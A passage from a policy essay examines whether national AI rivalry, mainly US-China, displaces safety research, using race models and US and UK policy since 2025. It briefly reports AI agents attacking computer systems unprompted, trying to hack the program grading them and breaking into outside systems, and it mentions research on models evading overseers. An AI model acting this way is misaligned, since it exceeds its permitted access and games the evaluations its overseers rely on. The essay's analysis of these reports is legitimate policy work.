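| **Country keeps to baseline** | 70 | 43 |
| **Country accelerates** | 67 | 55 |

If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of a payoff of 100 or 40, an average of 70. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. The higher chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 12, but accelerating also lowers its payoff by 15, so neither country wants to accelerate first. RAND calls this a coordination game. Joint restraint is stable, but so is joint acceleration, because a country whose rival is accelerating gets 55 by accelerating too and only 43 by holding back.

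If c were less than 12, the two countries would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by accelerating, whatever the other did, but both would end up worse off than if both had held back.

Rivalry framing can turn the coordination game into a dilemma. If officials become convinced that coming second would be a catastrophe and lower their estimate of B from 40 to 10, the gain from accelerating alone rises to 18, which is more than the cost of 15. Lowering B has much the same effect here as greater enmity has in the older model.

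Talk can also do harm by making the countries more suspicious of each other, even if it doesn't change what anyone thinks victory is worth. With the original numbers, a country that accelerates loses 3 if its rival is holding back and gains 12 if its rival is accelerating too. Accelerating is therefore the better choice once the chance that the rival will do so exceeds one in five, so even moderate suspicion is enough to make a country accelerate, although both would be better off if both held back.

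Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. They write p for the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, C for the benefit each country gets from ordinary AI in the meantime if both hold back, and F for the benefit to one that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

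In the example with B = 10, the second bracket is 18 − 15 = 3. If the chance of AGI in a round is 10 per cent, ordinary AI has to be worth only 0.33 more to a cautious country than to one that accelerates, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it has to be worth 3 more. Announcing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder when the countries are already in a dilemma. Countries can also deter each other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but only if they can detect cheating.

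The RAND paper explains well why two countries might race. It can't show that racing displaces safety work, because it assumes this by defining the accelerated strategy as one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same costs and rewards, whereas Rendall and colleagues think only Washington is promoting the idea of a race. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

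Other writers doubt that the prisoner's dilemma fits. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build AI powerful enough to decide a war would carry such a high risk of war or loss of control that a country intent on survival should prefer to cooperate. They think the obstacle is a lack of trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, because they doubt that a winner could dominate the losers. But they chose the numbers themselves, and they leave open what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. The dispute is about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much the winner gains, and game theory can't settle either question.

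### How rivalry could help

Rivalry can increase the total research budget. Fear of Japan did so in Britain after the threatened research cut of 1981, and some of Alvey's money went to reliability research. If a scare triples the budget and safety research keeps its share, the extra funding can outweigh the effect of shorter deadlines. Three times as many researchers with half as long to study each generation of systems would still do one and a half times as much work on it.

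But the money has to reach safety research. The contrast between Alvey and DARPA's programme suggests this is most likely where officials already accept safety as part of the job and researchers have projects ready.

Governments that fear for national security can also fund safety work. An army wants weapons that it can control and that nobody else can take over. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, demanded formal verification before the civil departments did. A worried government might now want to improve AI companies' protection against theft. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people generally rate this protection at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding the best-resourced state. Some of the measures that keep spies out of a data centre could also help to contain a misbehaving model.

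However, security funding tends to go to research on threats from an enemy. A defence ministry may pay generously for tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and then keep the results secret. It has less reason to fund work on whether its own side's models can be trusted, unless it plans to rely on them. Most armed forces probably will, so the argument that security funding can support safety research is stronger than it would be if they only feared other people's AI.

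The argument that a lead gives the leader more time comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI were reportedly read in American policy circles. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it, for example by doing extra alignment work at the critical moment. The race model partly supports him. With enmity at 0.4, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 1.

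Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leader gained its lead through skill or investment, not by skimping on safety, and if the lead lasts. Abiri's figures suggest it may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival can steal the leader's model, or train its own on the answers the leader's model gives to ordinary users. If leads are this short, Abiri is right that they aren't worth sacrificing safety for, but Aschenbrenner's plan also fails, because the leader has little time to give up for safety research.

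The leader must also want to use its lead to be more cautious. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether very advanced AI would be aligned. Some ways of gaining a lead also make the rival more hostile. If export controls doubled America's lead but also doubled China's enmity, the ratio of lead to enmity, Δ/e, would stay the same, and the leader would have no more room for caution than before.

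Another argument for speed is that alignment researchers need advanced models. Results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong ones can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument seriously. It counts against a long halt, but it is a much weaker reason to race, because researchers who need the newest model also need time to study it before the next one replaces it. Faster model development also does little for laws and treaties, which depend on legislatures and negotiators.

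Security experts also disagree. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable, while Miles Brundage expects unrestrained competition to end in disaster.

### What evidence would decide between them

The safety work done on each generation of models before its release would be more informative than annual spending on safety, because both sides can explain a rise in spending. Useful measures include how many people tested a model, for how long, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. If developers tested less and made fewer changes after governments began to invoke a foreign rival, that would support the view that a race displaces safety research, provided that ordinary business competition had not grown at the same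 time.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of national rivalry from that of commercial competition, since companies usually face both. One way to tell them apart is to look at timing. If American companies shorten their tests when an American competitor releases a model, but not when a Chinese company does, national rivalry is probably not the cause. Companies in countries whose politicians seldom talk of a race would also be a useful comparison, since they face much the same market.

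What a government institute works on matters as much as its size. An institute that doubles its staff but moves nearly all of them to work on cyberattacks and weapons has displaced alignment research, regardless of its budget. The best evidence that rivalry has stopped cooperation would be a joint project that officials cancelled or refused, naming the rival as the reason. A low number of joint papers by American and Chinese safety researchers would be weaker evidence, because there may never have been many.

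Politicians who drop an AI rule often cite China, but they might have dropped it anyway. A government that is also cutting environmental and financial rules, where there is no race, probably dislikes regulation in general. The case for displacement is stronger if the government keeps those rules and relaxes only the ones on AI.

Aschenbrenner's argument is the easiest to test, at least in principle. If a lead makes developers more cautious, those in the leading country should spend longer on safety when their rivals are a year behind than when they are two months behind. If they release models at the same pace in both cases, they are not using the lead for safety.

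## The United States since 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight and asked his officials for a plan to keep America dominant in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which they finished in July, has "Winning the Race" on its cover.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the White House, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and America must win this race as it won the space race. The introduction mentions "competitors" but not China, much as DARPA kept Japan out of the opening chapters of its own plan in 1983. In later sections, officials contrast China's fast-growing electricity supply with America's stagnant one and propose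 to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

Much of the plan aims to cut regulation. It directs agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, and states with burdensome AI laws may lose federal money. The White House says this is necessary "to maintain global leadership", a bargain Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice. But competition with China is probably not the main cause. The plan relies on Trump's January 2025 order to cut regulation throughout the government, and it rejects "radical climate dogma" along with red tape. An administration loosening so many kinds of rules would probably have loosened those on AI without a rival, although the competition made the decision easier to defend.

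The plan gives safety research more attention than its title suggests. It has a section on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it can't be trusted) and robustness (making a model hard for attackers to trick). The White House concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends that DARPA lead a research programme on all three areas and that the next national plan for AI research prioritise them.

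Its reason is mainly military. If nobody can predict what a system will do, the armed forces can't safely use it where lives are at stake. The summary in *Trump's Plan for AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also highlights this reason. So the desire for an advantage over other countries produced an official argument for safety research. DARPA's 1983 plan, by contrast, had no separate heading for safety.

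*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the policy group ARI, treats "a call for major investment" in this research as central to the plan. That is too generous, because the White House attached no funding figure to the recommendation. Alvey's software engineers, by contrast, had a budget of £70 million before they had any projects.

The plan also calls for research on how to evaluate AI systems, guidelines to help federal agencies run their own tests, places to try out new systems in realistic conditions, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods. Some of this work is about safety, and some is about whether a product works well enough to sell.

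The White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This narrowed the official idea of risk for reasons unrelated to China. The White House presented the change as a defence of free speech and of freedom from ideological bias.

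### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models and develop guidance on making them safe. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Action Plan, published the following month, shows what the Trump administration wanted from CAISI.

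The plan gives CAISI a part in more than a dozen recommendations. The main one is to work with developers to test their leading models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also has CAISI help DARPA with its research on interpretability and control, so some alignment work remained part of its role after the change of name.

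Three of CAISI's tasks concern foreign AI. It was to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' systems that Americans might be using, and help the intelligence agencies follow foreign AI projects. Some of this is safety research, since a hidden weakness in a system that runs a power station could kill people. But a researcher who spends a month on the political opinions of a Chinese chatbot can't spend that month finding out whether an American model deceives its users. Unless CAISI added enough staff to cover the extra work, national rivalry drew attention away from safety research, whatever happened to the budget.

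Rivalry also gave the White House a reason to test American models. The White House argued that because America leads, the dangers of American models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. Even an official who cared only about beating China would therefore want to know what the best American model could do in the wrong hands. The argument works well for weapons and cyberattacks, but less well for a model that misleads its own developers, which endangers Americans whether or not China ever builds one.

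Without staff and budget figures from both periods, it is hard to tell whether CAISI has less money or fewer people than the institute it replaced. News about CAISI in 2026 was mostly about its leadership and legal standing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. Congress would still have to decide later whether to provide the money. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after the administration had chosen him.

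By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that describes the centre as "tiny". The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials, who are supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered the government in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

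The end of publication is the most serious loss, because outside researchers can't check or build on tests they never see. Rivalry might explain it, since security agencies like to keep such results from an enemy, but so might the office's small size and lack of a permanent head. The vacancy looks more like ordinary trouble in government than a result of competition with China. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) treats the problem as a general loss of government expertise that has to be rebuilt.

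### Testing before release

When Trump returned to office, he abolished Biden's system of AI oversight, but in 2026 he brought part of it back. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had built a model called Mythos that was alarmingly good at cyberattacks. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before their release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the news and said that Mythos "could have wreaked havoc on the internet" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

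A draft order from later that month would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. Trump was due to sign it in late May but postponed it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. It also let companies decide whether to submit their models, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

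Government testers therefore got 30 days instead of the 90 in the draft, and only for models whose developers agreed. This was still a gain over the previous seventeen months. The cut is evidence of lobbying by companies that wanted to release their products sooner. They may well have mentioned China, but they would have had the same commercial reason to object if China had no AI industry.

The government could also be much stricter. That same month it banned two models made by the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export control laws, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, because the country had no safety laws specific to AI. This supports the view that a government worried about national security will sometimes act on safety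 when it would otherwise leave an industry alone. However, the ban addressed only a danger that officials already recognised as a security threat.

### The Genesis Mission and research money

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of basic American research with AI. It had no defined budget until July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion. According to IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), he called the mission "the crown jewel of American AI for science".

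At the same hearing, Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the $5 billion was to come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports much of the country's university research, and from NASA and other agencies. It is therefore fairly clear that some other American research has to shrink, whereas in Britain in 1983 it was unclear whether the Alvey money came at the expense of other research.

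Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on research, including $5 million on AI safety. Its budget then falls to $90 million, and it has to put $10 million of that into Genesis. If safety research still gets 5% of the remaining $80 million, it receives $4 million, a fifth less than before. Half of that loss comes from the general cut and half from Genesis, and only the Genesis half has anything to do with China. Genesis could make up the whole $1 million by funding safety research itself, but its purpose is to use AI in science, not to study it.

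The White House report that appeared the day before the hearing explicitly invokes national rivalry. *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI* (Chow, 2026) quotes its warning that China has matched American research spending, "a situation America did not face even during the Cold War". The report proposes moving billions of dollars from universities to individual scientists and AI projects. The government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, so the $5 billion for Genesis would be only 2.5 per cent of that even if agencies spent it all in a single year. The wider shift away from universities could matter much more to safety researchers, many of whom work there.

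Rivalry is a poor explanation for the fall in the total, however, because a government worried that China had caught up in research spending would normally spend more. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of strengthening "the hand of China while decimating the US research enterprise". Both parties argued from the Chinese threat, but she used it to defend existing research, so fear of a rival can help protect a science budget as well as divert money from it.

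Some other losses also had domestic causes. Committee members asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up. Kratsios said he didn't know the details but that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. The administration also wanted political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, to choose which proposals receive grants. Kratsios defended this by saying too few existing grants went to groundbreaking ideas. A safety researcher who lost a grant in either way would have lost it because of a dispute over who controls American science.

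These totals do not separate AI safety from other subjects, so the size of any loss to safety research is unknown. Safety researchers could share in at least one gain, a centre that the NSF launched in September 2026 to give more researchers access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). The Action Plan had asked for something similar. University researchers need a lot of computing power to study large models, and few can afford it.

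### The dispute over pace

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack into the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

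Amodei did not want to halt development. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access that its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
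- The democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including a way to check that everyone complies.

He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He called the newer models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, developers no longer need to hurry to build advanced models for researchers to study.

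Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed, but Trump did not. Two days after the call, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that Trump had told journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, that America was leading China, and that he wanted to keep it that way. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Trump also described the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that helped China, while Chinese state media called it an American plan to hold China back.

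This is the clearest recent case of a government citing a rival to reject a safety measure. But Trump also called the danger "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world, which might have been reason enough to reject the measure even without China. China may have been a convenient argument for him, as Japan was for Robert Cooper, though there is no admission like Cooper's to prove it.

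Sacks raised a different objection. If the companies found their unreleased models frightening, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would handicap newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He had a point, since nothing prevented Anthropic from delaying its own models. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement.

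### Amodei's condition

Amodei's own proposal contained a large exception for China. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argued that if China took the lead, its developers would take risks with alignment that American companies were trying to avoid. He also argued that even if those developers made their systems safe, China could then dominate the democracies militarily, for example with drones.

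This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of "cashing in" a lead, and it has the same limit, which is that a lead can be used up only once. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and add two months of safety work to each new model, while China continues at its old speed. After four models the lead is gone, and Amodei's condition would require the Americans to return to their old pace. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because slower American development would then slow China's too.

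Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. An agreement among democracies can provide that much time only if the American lead is that long. Otherwise, most of it would have to come from his third step, an agreement with China. He admitted that some of his steps might be much harder to achieve than others. The US government had not ruled out all contact with China, and that same month it set up a hotline with the Chinese government for reporting AI incidents.

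Bauschard, who teaches debating, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. A country can have the best AI models and still be behind in factories, robots or energy. He wants Amodei to say what a Chinese lead would allow China to do, and for how long. He also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so tempt it to attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects.

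His other complaint is less fair. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control, then assuming in his discussion of China that it will obey whichever state builds it. But Amodei first mentioned the risk that Chinese systems would be misaligned, then added the military danger in case China avoided misalignment.

Anthropic had already argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei and Trump therefore largely agreed about China, but they disagreed about how dangerous AI is, which led Amodei to ask for a slowdown and Trump to refuse it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), thinks Amodei's concern about China sets him apart from Altman and from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who see the race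 mainly as an economic one.

Other critics thought China was a distraction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race among a handful of American companies for market share and investors' money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public. If Karpf is right about what drives the race, ending the rivalry with China would do little to make the companies more careful.

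### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. A second team inside the company should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the other three layers.

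The accord could increase demand for safety work, because a company that took it seriously would have to hire people and pay evaluators. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start. Trump signed it too, two weeks after he had dismissed the danger as a hoax. Several companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and this seems to have influenced him more than the companies' arguments did.

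On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. During the presentation, Basu writes, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If competition was the reason, it was not necessarily competition with China, because OpenAI also had a domestic rival in Anthropic.

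But Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is some evidence that competition does not always override safety, though the delay may have done OpenAI little harm, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, and proposed a law to make such access general. The law would also require companies to assess risks and submit to tests and audits, and would set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

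## Britain since 2023

Britain has no leading AI developer of its own to speed up or slow down. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. British governments since 2023 have instead tested other countries' models, paid for safety research, and tried to build up British computing power and British AI firms. One body has handled most of the testing and safety funding, and others have handled computing power and support for firms, so safety spending is easier to track separately from industry spending than in the United States.

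### The institute's founding

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November it held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where representatives of 28 countries agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should cooperate on the risks. The government also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Two descriptions of AISI's purpose did not mention a foreign competitor. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, described it as working on "advanced AI safety for the public interest", according to SC Media UK. Its stated aim was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, eWeek reported when the institute changed its name.

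Competition entered British AI policy with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which Keir Starmer's Labour government had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford warned that Britain, the world's third-largest AI market, "risks falling behind" the United States and China. He wanted at least twenty times as much public computing power for AI by 2030, faster use of AI in public services, and more British AI companies. The technology secretary told Parliament that the aim was "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

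### The new name

Peter Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. He gave two reasons, security and growth, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The new name would reflect work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. On growth, he argued that people who trust AI will use more of it.

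The government said in the same announcement that AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said that its work "won't change", which could be true only if AISI had never done much on those subjects. Ten days later he told Parliament that the staff had "always focussed on" security risks, and Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, had said much the same in February's announcement. This is wrong about AISI's published aims, which covered social harms in 2023, but it may be right about how the staff spent their time.

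Kyle's case relied less on rivalry than on growth or security. Near the end of his statement, he called on democracies to rally "to maintain our leadership in AI". He also wanted AISI to test models "wherever they come from". He probably meant Chinese models, since he had just praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, but he named no other country.

Critics thought he had changed more than the name. Technology experts told The Independent that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety'" towards national security (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

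Two months later, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a broader version of the complaint. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race has let AI companies and their allies redefine safety to suit themselves. Engineers traditionally estimate how likely a system is to hurt someone and compare that risk with a limit that society has accepted. One early proposal for nuclear power, for example, set an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a race doesn't justify abandoning these methods, since American researchers developed them during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

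The argument was mainly about the American military, but it would also have applied to AISI when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Testing can show that a model helps a novice with a cyberattack, but someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before calling the result safe or unsafe. Restoring the word "safety" to the institute's name would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

The government replied to the charge about bias by saying that other officials were dealing with it. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and to his department's work on AI assurance, which concerns whether organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He gave no figures for either, so his letter does not show whether work on bias had lost funding.

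Competition with China is unlikely to have caused whatever AISI lost here. Bias and free speech had become awkward subjects in Washington, and that July the White House ordered its own standards body to drop similar topics. Kyle may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally, though he didn't say so.

### Whether the research changed

If "security" had replaced "safety" in practice, one would expect AISI to have moved from studying how AI itself goes wrong to studying how criminals and enemies use it. Kyle had allowed for both kinds of research. He cited an international scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come "from the models themselves".

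More than a year later, the AI Security Institute listed seven examples of its research areas. Two of them, cyber misuse and safeguards against misuse, would suit any security agency. Three are about the models: alignment, control and autonomy. Autonomy includes whether a model can copy itself or evade its overseers. The other two are human influence, meaning whether AI could manipulate people's views, and societal resilience.

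Some of the interest in social harms therefore survived under other headings, though the interest in bias clearly did not. AISI's researchers have published a large study in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject that obviously matters to free political debate.

Some of the work serves both safety and rivalry. According to the AI Security Institute, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Safety officials can use this figure to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous ability. Because both models are Chinese, strategists can also use it to judge roughly how far China's open models are behind on cyber tasks. The gap is much shorter than the year or two that Dario Amodei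 hoped to gain for alignment work.

AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The only earlier figure for comparison is the taskforce's initial £100 million. If that money was for two years, the annual budget has risen by about a third, and if it was for one year, the budget has fallen by about a third. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of 45 per cent.

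Security has gained influence as well. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. But its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from the AI companies, and the institute's advice to ministers has not narrowed to crime and espionage. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, that AI might soon advance faster than people could oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also told him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI made this its main message to the prime minister, which suggests that it has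 not given up on alignment.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest addition since its change of name is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding.

The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million each. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research funder UK Research and Innovation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined in February 2026, along with three smaller funders. By then total funding was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

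The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that average would have cost about another £18 million, although the reviewers may have had good reasons for turning them down.

The grants are for fairly basic research. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes an explanation and another checks it. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act on its own as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone or pursue a hidden aim. Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying what an AI system should remember and what it should forget. Designers can make a machine forget on command,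 which people can't do, and use this to shape how the machine behaves.

A Stanford group is working on the training process, which searches for settings that make a model perform well. Many settings can do so, and researchers can't easily predict which ones the search will find. Some may produce a worse-behaved model than others. With the Stanford method, the outcome should follow a known probability distribution, so researchers could estimate the chances of a bad result and try to steer away from it. The group will also test whether a related change makes training faster. If it does, the grant will have helped advance AI as well as make it safer.

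None of the three projects has much to do with crime or hostile states, so critics of the new name might have expected AISI to neglect this kind of research. The security agenda has a separate, smaller programme of £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as misuse and the failure of critical systems. The government justified this programme partly by saying that public trust would remove barriers to adopting AI. As in the 1980s, officials found it easier to fund safety when they could present it as good for business.

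Some British safety research takes place outside AISI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research with a high risk of failure, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in formal verification among the programme's teams, so the government is again paying for the mathematical approach to safety that Alvey supported.

Companies are contributing too. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million in computing power over five years. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that this is capacity, not grant money. Researchers will still need other funding for their salaries.

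### The Sovereign AI Unit

The announcement of AISI's new name also covered the Sovereign AI Unit, which the government had already set up to build British capability. The unit had just negotiated its first agreement, with the American company Anthropic, on using AI in public services and scientific research.

The unit's purpose became clearer by the end of the year. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote to the Commons science committee that sovereign capability meant having what Britain needed "to become a global leader in AI". Kendall (2025) allocated up to £500 million for the unit to turn promising start-ups into "national AI champions" that could compete with established companies. She also listed £250 million for free computing power for British researchers and start-ups, up to £100 million to buy British AI chips once they performed well enough, and £137 million for using AI in science.

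The unit now runs as a venture capital fund. The UK Sovereign AI Fund invests £1 million to £10 million at a time and promises to help founders "win everywhere". It also offers companies up to a million hours on AI chips, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. In November 2026 it backed Fractile, which designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Twelve days later, the Cabinet Office announced an investment in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (*Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026).

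The largest sums are for hardware. In June 2026, his last full month in office, Starmer announced £1.1 billion for chips and computing, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Burnham's government kept the policy. By July it was combining chips, drones and AI in one industrial strategy that linked growth to national security, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). An AI sovereignty plan followed, also worth £1.1 billion, which is probably much the same money Starmer had announced. Of this, £750 million was for a national supercomputer and British chips.

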